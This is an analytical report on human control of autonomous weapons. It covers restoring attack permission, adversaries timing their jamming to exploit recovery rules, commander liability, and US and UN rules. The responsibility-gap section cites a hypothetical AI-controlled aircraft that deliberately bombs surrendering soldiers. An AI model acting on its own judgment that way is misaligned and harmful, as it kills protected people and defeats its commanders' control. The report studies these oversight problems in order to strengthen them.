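The committee also wants the armed forces to be able to investigate incidents, and warns that the causes may be hard to identify. A commander may therefore have to withdraw autonomy from a whole fleet before anyone knows what went wrong. None of the committee's 25 guidelines explains how to restore a weapon's permission to operate autonomously afterwards. Guideline G7 requires the chain of command to approve any new framework in an emergency, but restoring an old permission doesn't create a new framework.

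### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

Oktenli's August article deals mainly with restoration. In his example, a loitering munition loses its data link and reliable satellite navigation, while smoke or decoys spoil its view. The munition correctly loses permission to attack. Then a single good position update arrives, or the target track becomes steady for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the exact reverse of failure, full permission returns at once, although the evidence is still poor. An enemy could exploit this by controlling when the interference stops.

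Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon should lose the permission as soon as a mandatory condition fails. Restoring it should require good evidence over a longer period, independent confirmation, fresh operator input, or some combination of these. He leaves the exact requirements to each weapon and mission. In the second Patriot shootdown, a single order to make the launchers ready restored full permission to fire, which shows why restoration needs its own rule.

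Engineers use hysteresis, which means setting a different threshold for switching in each direction, to stop a system from switching rapidly back and forth. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, because with a single threshold of 20 it would keep switching on and off. For a weapon, the threshold for regaining permission to operate autonomously should be stricter than the one for losing it.

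Suppose a munition may attack while its confidence in a target is at least 0.90. Under a stricter rule, it loses permission to attack when its confidence falls below 0.90, and regains permission only after its confidence stays above 0.95 over several readings and an operator renews it.

| Reading | Single threshold of 0.90 | Stricter rule for regaining permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.93 | May attack | May attack |
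| 0.88 | Loses permission | Loses permission |
| 0.91 | Regains permission | Still without permission |
| 0.89 | Loses permission | Still without permission |
| 0.96 | Regains permission | Still without permission |

The permission changes four times with the single threshold, a pattern Oktenli calls "permission flapping", but once under the stricter rule. The final reading of 0.96 is high enough, but it is only one reading, and no operator has renewed the permission.

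The requirement for sustained readings matters as much as the higher threshold. If the munition took ten readings a second, and they varied randomly around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a single threshold of 0.90 would change the permission about five times a second. About one reading in 160 would exceed 0.95, so a rule that required only one such reading would restore permission after about 16 seconds on average, even though nothing had improved.

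But a rule can also be too strict. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a paper on autonomous software in IT systems, notes that designers have to calibrate hysteresis on both sides. Suppose the munition must produce 30 readings in a row above 0.95, which takes at least three seconds. If it is working well and nine readings in ten exceed 0.95, it will wait about 23 seconds on average. If haze reduces the share to six in ten, the average wait is 13 days. These figures treat the readings as independent, but real readings come in good and bad spells. A rule that tolerated a few low readings would be more practical.

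Oktenli wants testers to plot the weapon's permissions over time while they jam and deceive it, to see whether it loses permission at the right point and whether short pulses of interference can make it switch back and forth. He would extend the legal review to the conditions for each change, because the changes may happen too quickly for anyone to review. So far, the evidence for his approach is limited. Oktenli (2026) published data from 250 runs of a drone simulation, but a simulation can't show how well the approach would survive a determined enemy.

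### Tying permission to current evidence

Even a carefully restored permission can go out of date before the munition uses it. Oktenli argues that the permission should lapse if the sensor evidence, software version, navigation solution, target track or policy changes before the attack.

A munition that loses track of its target should have to identify it again and obtain a new permission before attacking. Suppose a munition is following a tank it has permission to attack, and the tank passes behind some trees. An ambulance comes out on the other side, and the tracking software follows it as if it were the tank. If the permission is tied only to "the vehicle being tracked", it now covers the ambulance.

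The software version matters because the same score can mean something different after an update. In the example of the tyre-covered tanks, the retrained model flagged many more civilian vehicles carrying tyres. A score of 0.96 from that model is therefore different evidence from the 0.96 on which an operator approved an attack under the old model.

The permission could be a short digital record containing the software version, the track number, the position, the time and an expiry time. Just before an attack, the separate permission mechanism would compare the record with the munition's current state and block the attack if they didn't match.

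Designers can't tie the permission to a single camera image, because a new image replaces it within a fraction of a second, so they have to decide how much change to allow. If permission remains valid for two seconds without a fresh identification, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can move 28 metres in that time. That might not matter in a desert, but in a town it is enough to bring the car beside a bus queue.

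### The sanctuary objection

If a weapon loses permission to attack whenever its evidence gets worse, an enemy can protect an area by jamming continuously. Oktenli raises this objection and replies that leaving the permission in place would not defeat the jamming, but would let the weapon attack on poor evidence, which "converts uncertainty into permission".

He would instead have commanders decide in advance what a weapon may still do in poor conditions. It might navigate, observe, track a target, relay data or return. It could still attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors confirmed them, while others would need fresh outside confirmation.

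This works well for the supply route, where a mistaken attack could kill civilians. If a lorry in the convoy carries a jammer with a range of 300 metres, a munition flying at 50 metres per second can leave the jammed area in about six seconds and report what it detected. Artillery or a drone on a fibre-optic cable could then attack the convoy. But the commander may have neither within range, and then the supplies reach the town, so the lesser functions only partly make up for withdrawing the autonomy mode.

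Slow restoration also helps the enemy. If a munition needs 30 seconds of clean readings to regain permission, an enemy who jams it for one second in every 30 can stop it from attacking for as long as the jamming continues. The jammer then transmits only about 3% of the time, which makes it harder to find. Oktenli recognises that intermittent jamming takes few resources and is hard to locate, but he worries mainly about an enemy using it to restore permission too early. A commander has to consider both dangers. An operator with a working link and a clear picture could be allowed to approve a particular attack during the waiting period. The autonomy mode would stay withdrawn, but brief jamming would no longer protect a tank that the operator can clearly see.

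The commander might reasonably accept weaker evidence where there are no civilians. Over open desert, for example, a munition without a link might keep permission to attack tanks if its ordinary camera and heat sensor both identified them. Testers would have to check that the sensors fail independently, since thick smoke might blind both.

### Handing over to an unprepared crew

Withdrawing autonomy can overload the operator who is supposed to regain control. Suppose haze drifts over the road while 12 munitions are each tracking a vehicle, and all of them lose permission to attack without approval. The operator, who previously had to intervene only if an attack looked wrong, must now decide on every attack. At eight seconds each, the last decision comes after 96 seconds, and the operator will be tempted to approve the proposals without really checking them.

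Keeping the lower permissions helps, because the munitions continue to fly and track by themselves and nobody has to take over 12 sets of controls. In a June article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes that the system should also pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action, and abort if no authorisation arrives. An operator who can't keep up then loses targets but doesn't approve attacks by default. The display should also show why each munition lost its permission, since an operator may be able to judge a target despite a navigation fault but not through smoke.

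Crews need to practise this change in exercises, without warning and during a busy period. If they can't manage 12 proposals at once, the commander should launch fewer munitions or arrange for some to return automatically when they lose permission.

### When troops depend on the weapon

Doing nothing is usually the safe choice for a munition over a road, but it may be the most dangerous one for a ship under missile attack. If the ship's gun needed 30 seconds of clean readings before it could fire automatically again, it would not fire during the 15 seconds in which a missile covered the last five kilometres. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence under heavy attack needs a different recovery rule from a munition near civilians.

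The US Air Force faced this problem after the second shootdown, when it took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire. A narrower withdrawal might have kept automatic fire against ballistic missiles and required approval for everything else. But it would not have prevented that shootdown, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. Requiring confirmation from a second radar would have addressed that fault, if another radar had been available and able to respond in time.

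Before withdrawing a defence, a commander should find out what else protects the troops and, if there is time, move another system into place. The troops also need to be told, because they may be sleeping in tents instead of shelters, relying on the gun to stop incoming rockets. The commander should also stagger the times at which the guns' permissions expire and name a deputy who can renew them. Otherwise, if four guns around a base all lose permission at 06:00 and the officer who renews it is wounded at 05:50, the whole base loses its automatic defence at once.

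## When a commander is responsible for what the weapon does

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, investigators will ask whether the commander could have limited it, stopped it or withdrawn its autonomy mode, and if so, why that didn't happen. States in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes.

A prosecutor might charge a commander with ordering an unlawful attack, using a weapon recklessly, or failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Autonomy makes little difference to the first charge, but it makes the other two much harder to prove.

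### Intent and recklessness

Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, notes that commanders who use any weapon with the intent to break the law are personally responsible. A commander who sends loitering munitions to a road to kill the refugees on it is therefore responsible, even though software picks out each victim.

Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Suppose a commander has no wish to hit civilians, but knows the munitions often mistake farm vehicles for tanks and launches them over a busy farm road anyway. Whether this is a war crime depends partly on the court. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. According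 to *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023), ICC appeal judges have interpreted the second test as requiring virtual certainty, so knowing about a risk is usually not enough.

Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the ICRC's commentary takes that word to include recklessness. A national court might therefore convict a commander for recklessness when the ICC would not. Failing to take proper precautions breaches IHL but is not in itself an international crime, although the state may be held responsible for it. The armed forces can also discipline a careless officer.

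### Crimes by subordinates

Under command responsibility, a commander answers for crimes that other people committed. Article 28 of the Rome Statute has three main elements:

- Effective control: the commander had effective command or authority over the forces that committed the crimes. ICC trial judges have defined this as the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, or to report them to the competent authorities.
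- Knowledge: the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing crimes or about to commit them.
- Failure to act: the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to submit them for investigation.

The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. The ICRC stresses in a factsheet that this is not strict liability, because commanders only have to take steps within their power.

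Courts have disagreed about what knowledge makes a commander responsible. In the Blaškić case, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard and required that the commander had information that actually put them on notice. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, point out that the ICC's "should have known" standard is deliberately broader. But they warn that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no such information before the harm occurs.

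### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Two lawyers, Buchan and Tsagourias, argue that Article 28 can apply directly if an autonomous weapon is treated as a soldier, because a commander can direct the weapon, confine it to an area or withdraw it. Spadaro replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon, and nobody regards a howitzer as a subordinate. Command responsibility concerns a relationship between people, and many of the signs of control that the ICC looks for, such as the power to promote or discipline, make sense only for humans.

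A commander also has a duty to punish crimes or refer them to prosecutors, but nobody can punish or prosecute a munition. Since effective control means being able to carry out these duties, Spadaro concludes that a commander cannot have effective control over a machine.

Command responsibility also requires that somebody committed a crime. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, which a munition can't form. Buchan and Tsagourias think the outward act is enough, because a superior can be liable even when a subordinate has an excuse such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. Spadaro's seems the better reading of current law.

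The objection also protects people further up the chain of command. If the weapon's autonomy means that its operator had no criminal intent, there is no crime for which the operator's superior could be responsible under Article 28. The article still applies if a human subordinate commits a crime with the weapon, for example by deliberately setting its permitted area to include a refugee camp.

### Miller's model of control

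Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, uses the doctrine differently. Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes defining meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. Designers would have to make it possible for commanders to:

- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least where and when it operates;
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

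How much control a commander needs depends on the weapon and where it is used. For an anti-tank weapon slightly less reliable than a human, Miller thinks limiting where and when it operates could be enough on roads far from towns. Closer to a town, the commander might also need to set no-attack areas and, if the risk were still too high, have a human supervise the weapon.

The proposal still works as a design standard despite Spadaro's objection, because it requires only that commanders have what they need to do their job, not that the weapon be a subordinate. Spadaro also thinks the doctrine is useful for working out a superior's duties, which could include training operators to deactivate the weapon, obtaining reports on its attacks and ordering it to stand down after a malfunction.

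The proposal is weaker as an account of criminal liability. Miller says a commander who fails to take the necessary measures may be criminally liable, but under Article 28 a commander is liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If an operator launches the weapon in good faith and it hits an ambulance, there may be no such crime.

Miller accepts that a commander who took all reasonable measures is not liable for an unforeseeable failure, which he compares to a fault in a satellite-guided bomb. But he argues that a commander can escape liability this way only once, because the commander then has a duty to have the incident investigated and to prevent it from happening again. Spadaro agrees that a first malfunction puts both the operator and the superior on notice. If the operator keeps using the faulty weapon with a criminal state of mind, the operator commits a crime for which the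 superior can be held responsible.

This argument depends on what counts as the same failure. A munition might hit an ambulance in May, a combine harvester in June and a school bus in July, each time after a software update. A force could call each of these a first failure. Investigators should therefore ask whether the commander had reason to expect further mistakes of this general kind.

### The responsibility gap

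Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than the wording of a statute. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. His example is an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they could neither predict nor control what it chose to do. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
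- The commanding officer ordered the mission, but the machine chose the target. The more freely it chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
- The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense because it can't suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are not fully responsible for what they do.

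The argument is strongest for machines that form their own goals. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of his time were closer to long-range artillery, where the officer who decides to fire takes responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place. The same reasoning applies to the munitions over the supply route. Their commander can't foresee which harmless vehicle they will hit, but can know that they wrongly flag one in a hundred and decide whether to accept that risk. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, objects that international law governs human decisions and does not cover attacks without human intervention. But launching the weapon is a human decision, and the law can judge it by what the commander knew at the time.

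Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke looks to the military chain of command to determine who is responsible. Accepting responsibility in advance would at least give bereaved families someone to question. It would be fairer to a minister or general who chose it than to a captain ordered to sign, but it still wouldn't supply the intent that a criminal court requires.

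The state can also be responsible for the harm. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the rules on individual guilt do not affect state responsibility. Malik and colleagues explain that armed forces are organs of the state, so their conduct counts as the state's own, whether a person or a machine carried out the attack. But the state must also have broken a legal obligation, and it may not have done so if everyone took proper care. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", a system of state responsibility for harm by autonomous weapons. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), her reason is that no individual acts with the necessary intent. War torts could compensate a victim's family without anyone having to find a guilty officer. They would do less to deter careless officers, unless the state investigated and disciplined its own people.

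### The people who shape the weapon

Corn would move much of the blame from the commander in the field to the officials who buy the weapon and approve it for service. Field commanders train their soldiers and influence how they behave, which is why Corn thinks it makes sense to hold commanders responsible for their soldiers' crimes. But commanders have no such influence over the judgment of a truly autonomous weapon. He compares such a weapon to a recruit who goes into combat straight from basic training, without ever having trained with the unit.

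He says those who develop and procure such weapons should define precisely what the weapon is for, how it should achieve this and what limits will apply. They should also set national standards for compliance with the law, stricter than those for a human soldier, and refuse to field a weapon that fails them. Finally, they should have the weapon reviewed by expert lawyers who understand its technology. If the weapon then breaks the law because this process was objectively inadequate, the official who approved it would be responsible.

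This would give officials a strong reason to ask for better tests. But Corn admits that they rarely command anyone, so existing doctrine doesn't cover them. His proposal would need new law, and a prosecutor might have to link an official's signature to a death ten years later. He also expected experts to be able to debug an AI more thoroughly than anyone can assess a soldier. That is hard to do when they can learn almost nothing from a model's internal values.

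Corn probably underestimates the field commander's influence over less independent weapons. In the naval base example, closing the water at night reduced mistakes much more than halving the classifier's false-alarm rate. Procurement officials should answer for the error rate they accepted, and the commander should answer for using the weapon where that rate was too dangerous.

### A case: the unannounced update

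Suppose engineers install the retrained software that recognises tanks covered in tyres, but nobody tells the commander. Unlike the old version, the new one also flags 30% of civilian vehicles carrying tyres. That night a munition destroys a farmer's trailer loaded with tyres and kills the driver.

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. A commander who honestly believed that the munitions still had the old software and would ignore the trailer did not intend to hit it. The table varies what the commander knew and could do.

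| What the commander knew | What the commander could do | Who should answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, because the version check wrongly showed the old software | Set limits that suited the old version | Those who released the update without notice, and the state |
| Nothing, because the commander skipped a check that would have shown the change | Refuse to launch | The commander as well, probably through military discipline |
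| That the software had changed, but not how | Ask for the test results, wait, or avoid farm roads | Mainly the commander, for launching without asking |
| That the new version flags 30% of vehicles carrying tyres | Restore the old version or close the road | The commander, possibly for a war crime |
| Nothing until the first trailer was hit; a second was hit an hour later | Withdraw autonomy over a working link | For the second trailer, the commander and perhaps the operator |
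| The same, but jamming had cut the link | Nothing until the permission to attack expired | For the second trailer, whoever chose the expiry time and the lost-link setting |

Skipping the version check matters because, as Miller notes, commanders have a duty to seek reasonably available information. They can't rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. If headquarters had told the commander that the software was unchanged, much of the blame would move to headquarters.

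When the commander knows about the 30% error rate, the criminal case could depend on the amount of traffic. If ten trailers carrying tyres use the road each night, the chance that the software flags at least one is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and a prosecutor could argue that hitting one was virtually certain. With one trailer a night, the chance is only 30% and the case at the ICC would be much weaker, even though the commander has shown the same disregard for the driver.

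A commander who knows about the fault may be under orders to launch. Under Article 33, the order is a defence only if the commander had a legal duty to obey it, the commander did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The superior who gave the order would also have to answer for it.

### What investigators need to see

Investigators can only tell these situations apart if somebody kept the right records.

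| Question | Record |
| --- | --- |
| Which software chose the target? | The version and hash read from the munition at launch |
| Who knew about the update? | The notice, its recipients and when each of them opened it |
| What had the commander authorised? | The signed mission limits, any later changes, and the test results the commander had received |
| What did the munition detect? | Images, classification, score and position before the attack |
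| Could anyone have stopped it? | The operator's display, other alerts at the time, orders sent and received, and the state of the link |
| Had it happened before? | Incident reports on the same software, and what command did about them |

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, published a similar proposal in 2026 for strikes that an AI system recommends. The record would name the model and give its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. A separate flag would show if the model had recently been updated. The flag would change the documentation required and could trigger a review afterwards, but it would not stop the strike. In the trailer case, such a flag would have given the commander a reason to ask what had changed.

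When a munition explodes, it destroys the records stored on it, so it should transmit them before the attack. If it attacks without a communications link, another munition or a reconnaissance drone may have to record what happens. Someone outside the unit and the supplier should keep the original records, since both may have reasons to alter them.

Miller thinks investigators will also need AI that can explain its actions. Without it, he argues, commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. Explanations would help engineers fix a fault, but investigators can often establish responsibility without them. They could run the stored images of the trailer through both versions of the software. If the old version gave a score of 0.2 and the new one 0.93, the update probably made the difference, even if nobody can explain how the model reached either score.

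### When the power to intervene is only nominal

Records can also show that a commander never had a realistic chance to prevent the attack. The Cove's article describes an officer who receives a target recommendation from a partner country's AI model, which the officer did not build or review and can't fully audit. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal adviser. The officer can refuse, and is accountable for the strike under Australian law.

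This is a decision about a recommendation, but the same thing can happen with an autonomous weapon. A force could give one operator 18 munitions and an abort button, then blame the operator for not pressing it. Naming a responsible officer, like the "designated commander" in the US HALO bill, does not by itself solve this problem, because the officer may become a scapegoat for the people who chose the software, staffing and timetable.

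It is fair to blame a commander only if they have accurate information about the weapon, enough time to judge the attack, a control that works and the training to use it. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system's outcomes be traceable to a human who understood its capabilities. A commander no longer meets that condition after an unannounced update to the weapon. The commander also needs to be free to refuse. If every officer who aborts an attack loses a promotion, few will abort one, even with a working control.

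Armed forces could test whether an officer really had the power to stop an attack by putting other trained officers in the same position, with the same display, workload and time limit. If only 3 out of 20 stop the attack, punishing the original officer for not stopping it is hard to justify, but that officer has much more to explain if 18 do. As with planted errors in training, the officers being tested must not know in advance that they will face an attack they should stop.

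A commander should not automatically be excused because intervention was impossible, since the commander may have created the conditions that made it so. A commander who chose to launch 18 munitions with one operator, knowing that the operator could not check them all, is responsible for that choice. If headquarters ordered the launch and refused to send more operators, investigators should start with headquarters.

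## What national and international rules require

No treaty fixes how many munitions one operator may supervise, so if a headquarters assigned 18 to one operator, investigators would have to judge that decision against more general duties. Most rules on autonomous weapons state what a commander must achieve and leave the armed forces to decide how, and some are only proposals. To find out which powers are guaranteed, a commander has to check each rule's wording and whether it is binding.

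### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The existing rule closest to an override is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, under which attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The Protocol binds only states that have joined it, and the United States and Turkey have not. Customary law applies to all states, and the ICRC's 2005 study of it lists a similar rule, but that rule requires parties only to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

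Article 57 doesn't specify how the attacker should learn of the change or reach the weapon, so lawyers disagree about whether the article requires a live link between a person and an autonomous weapon.

Those who think the duty to cancel or suspend an attack doesn't require weapons to be recallable can point to artillery shells and many missiles, which nobody can recall and which are not unlawful for that reason. They can also cite Britain's declaration when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. Britain said the duty covers only people with the "authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack", which a commander doesn't have when a munition is out of contact.

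A shell usually lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire it, but a munition may circle over a supply route for six hours. If an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, as Boulanin and colleagues think, those six hours may count as a single attack, and refugees could reach the road in the fourth hour. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which is difficult for a commander who has given up every means of intervening.

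The best reading seems to lie between these two. Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. If a munition with a link is available and would be effective, the commander should normally use it. If no link can work through the jamming, the attack may still be lawful, but the commander must make a relevant change very unlikely, for example by keeping the mission short or closing the road.

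Software could cancel some attacks, for instance by breaking off when it detects a red cross on a vehicle. This precaution is useful but works only for changes that programmers foresaw, and the legal duty to cancel stays with people.

Article 57 does not address training data or software updates, and it has no separate rule on withdrawing the autonomy mode. But a commander who left the mode on after learning that a munition had hit an ambulance could hardly claim to have taken the constant care it requires in the next attack.

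### The Pentagon's directive

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that, in the US view, the appropriate level depends on the weapon, the mission and even the function. A defence against drones may need less live human input than a loitering munition in a city.

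According to the Lieber Institute post, the standard means that people must be able to understand the weapon, intervene, and override it when necessary. The directive's wording is less demanding. It requires that operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions, but it doesn't require a link to the weapon throughout the mission or human approval of each attack.

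Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete its attacks within the time frame and area the commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If jamming had cut the link to the operator, a munition still chasing a tank when its permitted hours ended would have to break off the attack. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so an order covering a whole province for a month could comply.

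The directive also requires realistic testing, and retesting after software changes. Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. The officials approve a type of weapon, so they can't tell whether a particular commander will use it on a suitable road.

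The 2023 version of the directive may be replaced. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, which it can do without a vote in Congress. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese news agency report that draws on the *Washington Post*.

### The HALO bill

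A statute would be harder to change than the directive. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO bill, would put much of the directive into law and add to it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill is not binding unless it is enacted.

The bill would require the Pentagon to name a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements. This officer would be accountable however much AI contributed to choosing the target, and would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, this would often mean a general far from the supply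 route. A general is better placed than a captain to refuse a bad staffing plan, but can't control individual attacks by fifty munitions. It would make more sense to name the officer who sets the mission limits.

Those limits would cover targets, area and time, and the weapon could not widen them without explicit human authorisation. If it could not complete an attack within them, it would have to stop until both an operator and a commander had evaluated the situation. The directive accepts an operator's input alone. The evaluation would have to identify deficiencies and recommend changes before preparations for an attack restarted.

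This is close to a procedure for restoring autonomy, which the directive lacks. But the procedure doesn't depend on why the weapon stopped. A munition that broke off its attack because a tank had left the permitted area would need the same assessment as one with a recognition fault.

The bill would also require clear procedures for operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". A single off switch might satisfy this, so the bill should require a separate way to withdraw permission to attack.

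Under the bill, if communications fail, a weapon on an unmanned platform could not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2012 version of the directive had this rule for semi-autonomous weapons, and the bill extends it to autonomous ones. The wording is ambiguous because it covers "general classes or specific types of targets" as well as individual targets and specific groups. If an operator approves "armoured vehicles" before launch and a jammer then cuts the link, the weapon must hold fire on a strict reading, because nobody selected the particular tank it finds. A looser reading would allow it to attack any tank, since the operator selected the whole class.

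The strict reading fits better with the bill's definitions, which distinguish a particular formation of tanks from tanks in general. It would also rule out much of the "autonomy from launch" that Petraeus and Flanagan expect. Under the looser reading, the safeguard would add almost nothing to the original mission limits, so Congress should specify which reading it intends before it votes.

The most useful addition for software is continuous monitoring. The Pentagon would need procedures for noticing when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for new tests or another legal review. A rule about modifications to the weapon would not cover changes in its surroundings, such as the combine harvesters that appear on the roads in August. However, the duty applies only "to the greatest extent possible", and the Pentagon would write the procedures itself.

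### The UN text on human judgement and control

International talks take place mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on "elements of an instrument", a deliberately vague phrase that allows for either a treaty or voluntary guidelines. Their work centred on the formula "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

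GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from December 2025, lists measures that states should take to ensure this kind of control:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through learning during the mission;
- ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" give it a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it;
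- keep it under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.

The draft also calls for realistic testing, training for commanders and operators, measures against automation bias, and a review of modifications that significantly affect how the weapon selects and attacks targets. This is a good list of what a commander needs, and it is more specific about limits than the US directive. But "and/or" leaves a large loophole, because a munition that nobody can contact would still meet the measure on deactivation if it destroyed itself after six hours.

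According to the Lieber Institute post, over 70 states at the March 2026 session supported a binding standard of human control, but the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argued that no fixed threshold could suit every weapon and mission, that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, and that new standards would hamper forces whose enemies ignored them.

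The first argument would be good against a rule such as one operator per munition, or the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed. It is much weaker against the December draft, which contains no numbers and uses the word "context-appropriate". The underlying disagreement seems to be about whether the standard should be binding and about the word "control", which suggests that someone must be able to act after launch.

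The text became weaker over the following months. On 3 September, the chair explained that he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transfers because some delegations would not accept treaty language such as "shall" (United Nations, 2026). Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted its removal. On the last day, according to Tan, US and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten lawyers, got further safeguards deleted in a closed meeting. The deleted passages required weapons to operate predictably and reliably, asked users to consider ethics, and called for a human to review targets identified by AI before a strike.

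The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a sentry gun with an automatic mode would count even if its owner always used human approval. Withdrawing the autonomy mode therefore wouldn't take a weapon outside the rules. According to the post, the definition may also cover sensors and software elsewhere in a network, which states might then have to include in legal reviews.

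According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session, the chair added that a particular formation identified by the people planning the attack is a "specific group of targets", but a category such as "tanks", from which the weapon chooses its own target, is not. A weapon sent to attack tanks in general therefore remains within the definition. The HALO bill makes almost the same distinction.

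The table compares the four rules by the powers they secure. It uses the December draft of the UN text, which the experts later changed.

| Rule | Legal force | Setting limits | Training and updates | Intervening | Withdrawing autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 57 | Binds states that joined the Protocol | Only through the general duty of precaution | Nothing specific | Cancel or suspend an unlawful attack | Nothing specific |
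| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Time, area and other constraints | Realistic tests, and retests after software changes | Outside its limits, the weapon stops or asks an operator | Procedures to deactivate functions |
| HALO bill | None unless enacted | Targets, time and area, which only people may widen | Continuous monitoring | Procedures to terminate; the weapon stops if it can't keep to its limits | Procedures to disable functions; no new targets after the link fails |
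| UN draft, December 2025 | None | Targets, time, area and number of attacks | Tests, and review of significant modifications | Timely deactivation or an automatic mechanism | No separate rule |

### What states want

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second was a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, which is a military objective only while they use it and may be full of civilians again by the time the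 weapon strikes.

Under these two rules, an automatic sentry gun aimed at intruders would be unlawful. Munitions over the supply route could attack tanks, but not vehicles simply because three were travelling together. Attacks on fuel tankers would be legally doubtful, since many are civilian. Armed forces would have to forgo some valuable targets, but they would make fewer of the mistakes that limits set in advance are worst at preventing.

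France has for several years backed a two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest. This matches its distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, France's delegate reminded the group in September that the text was not a treaty and said France could live with it as it stood.

China's 2022 working paper to the experts also separated unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones, but defined the unacceptable ones very narrowly. An unacceptable weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, be impossible to terminate once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve beyond human expectations. If all five conditions must hold, a weapon with a working abort command would not be prohibited, however poor its target recognition.

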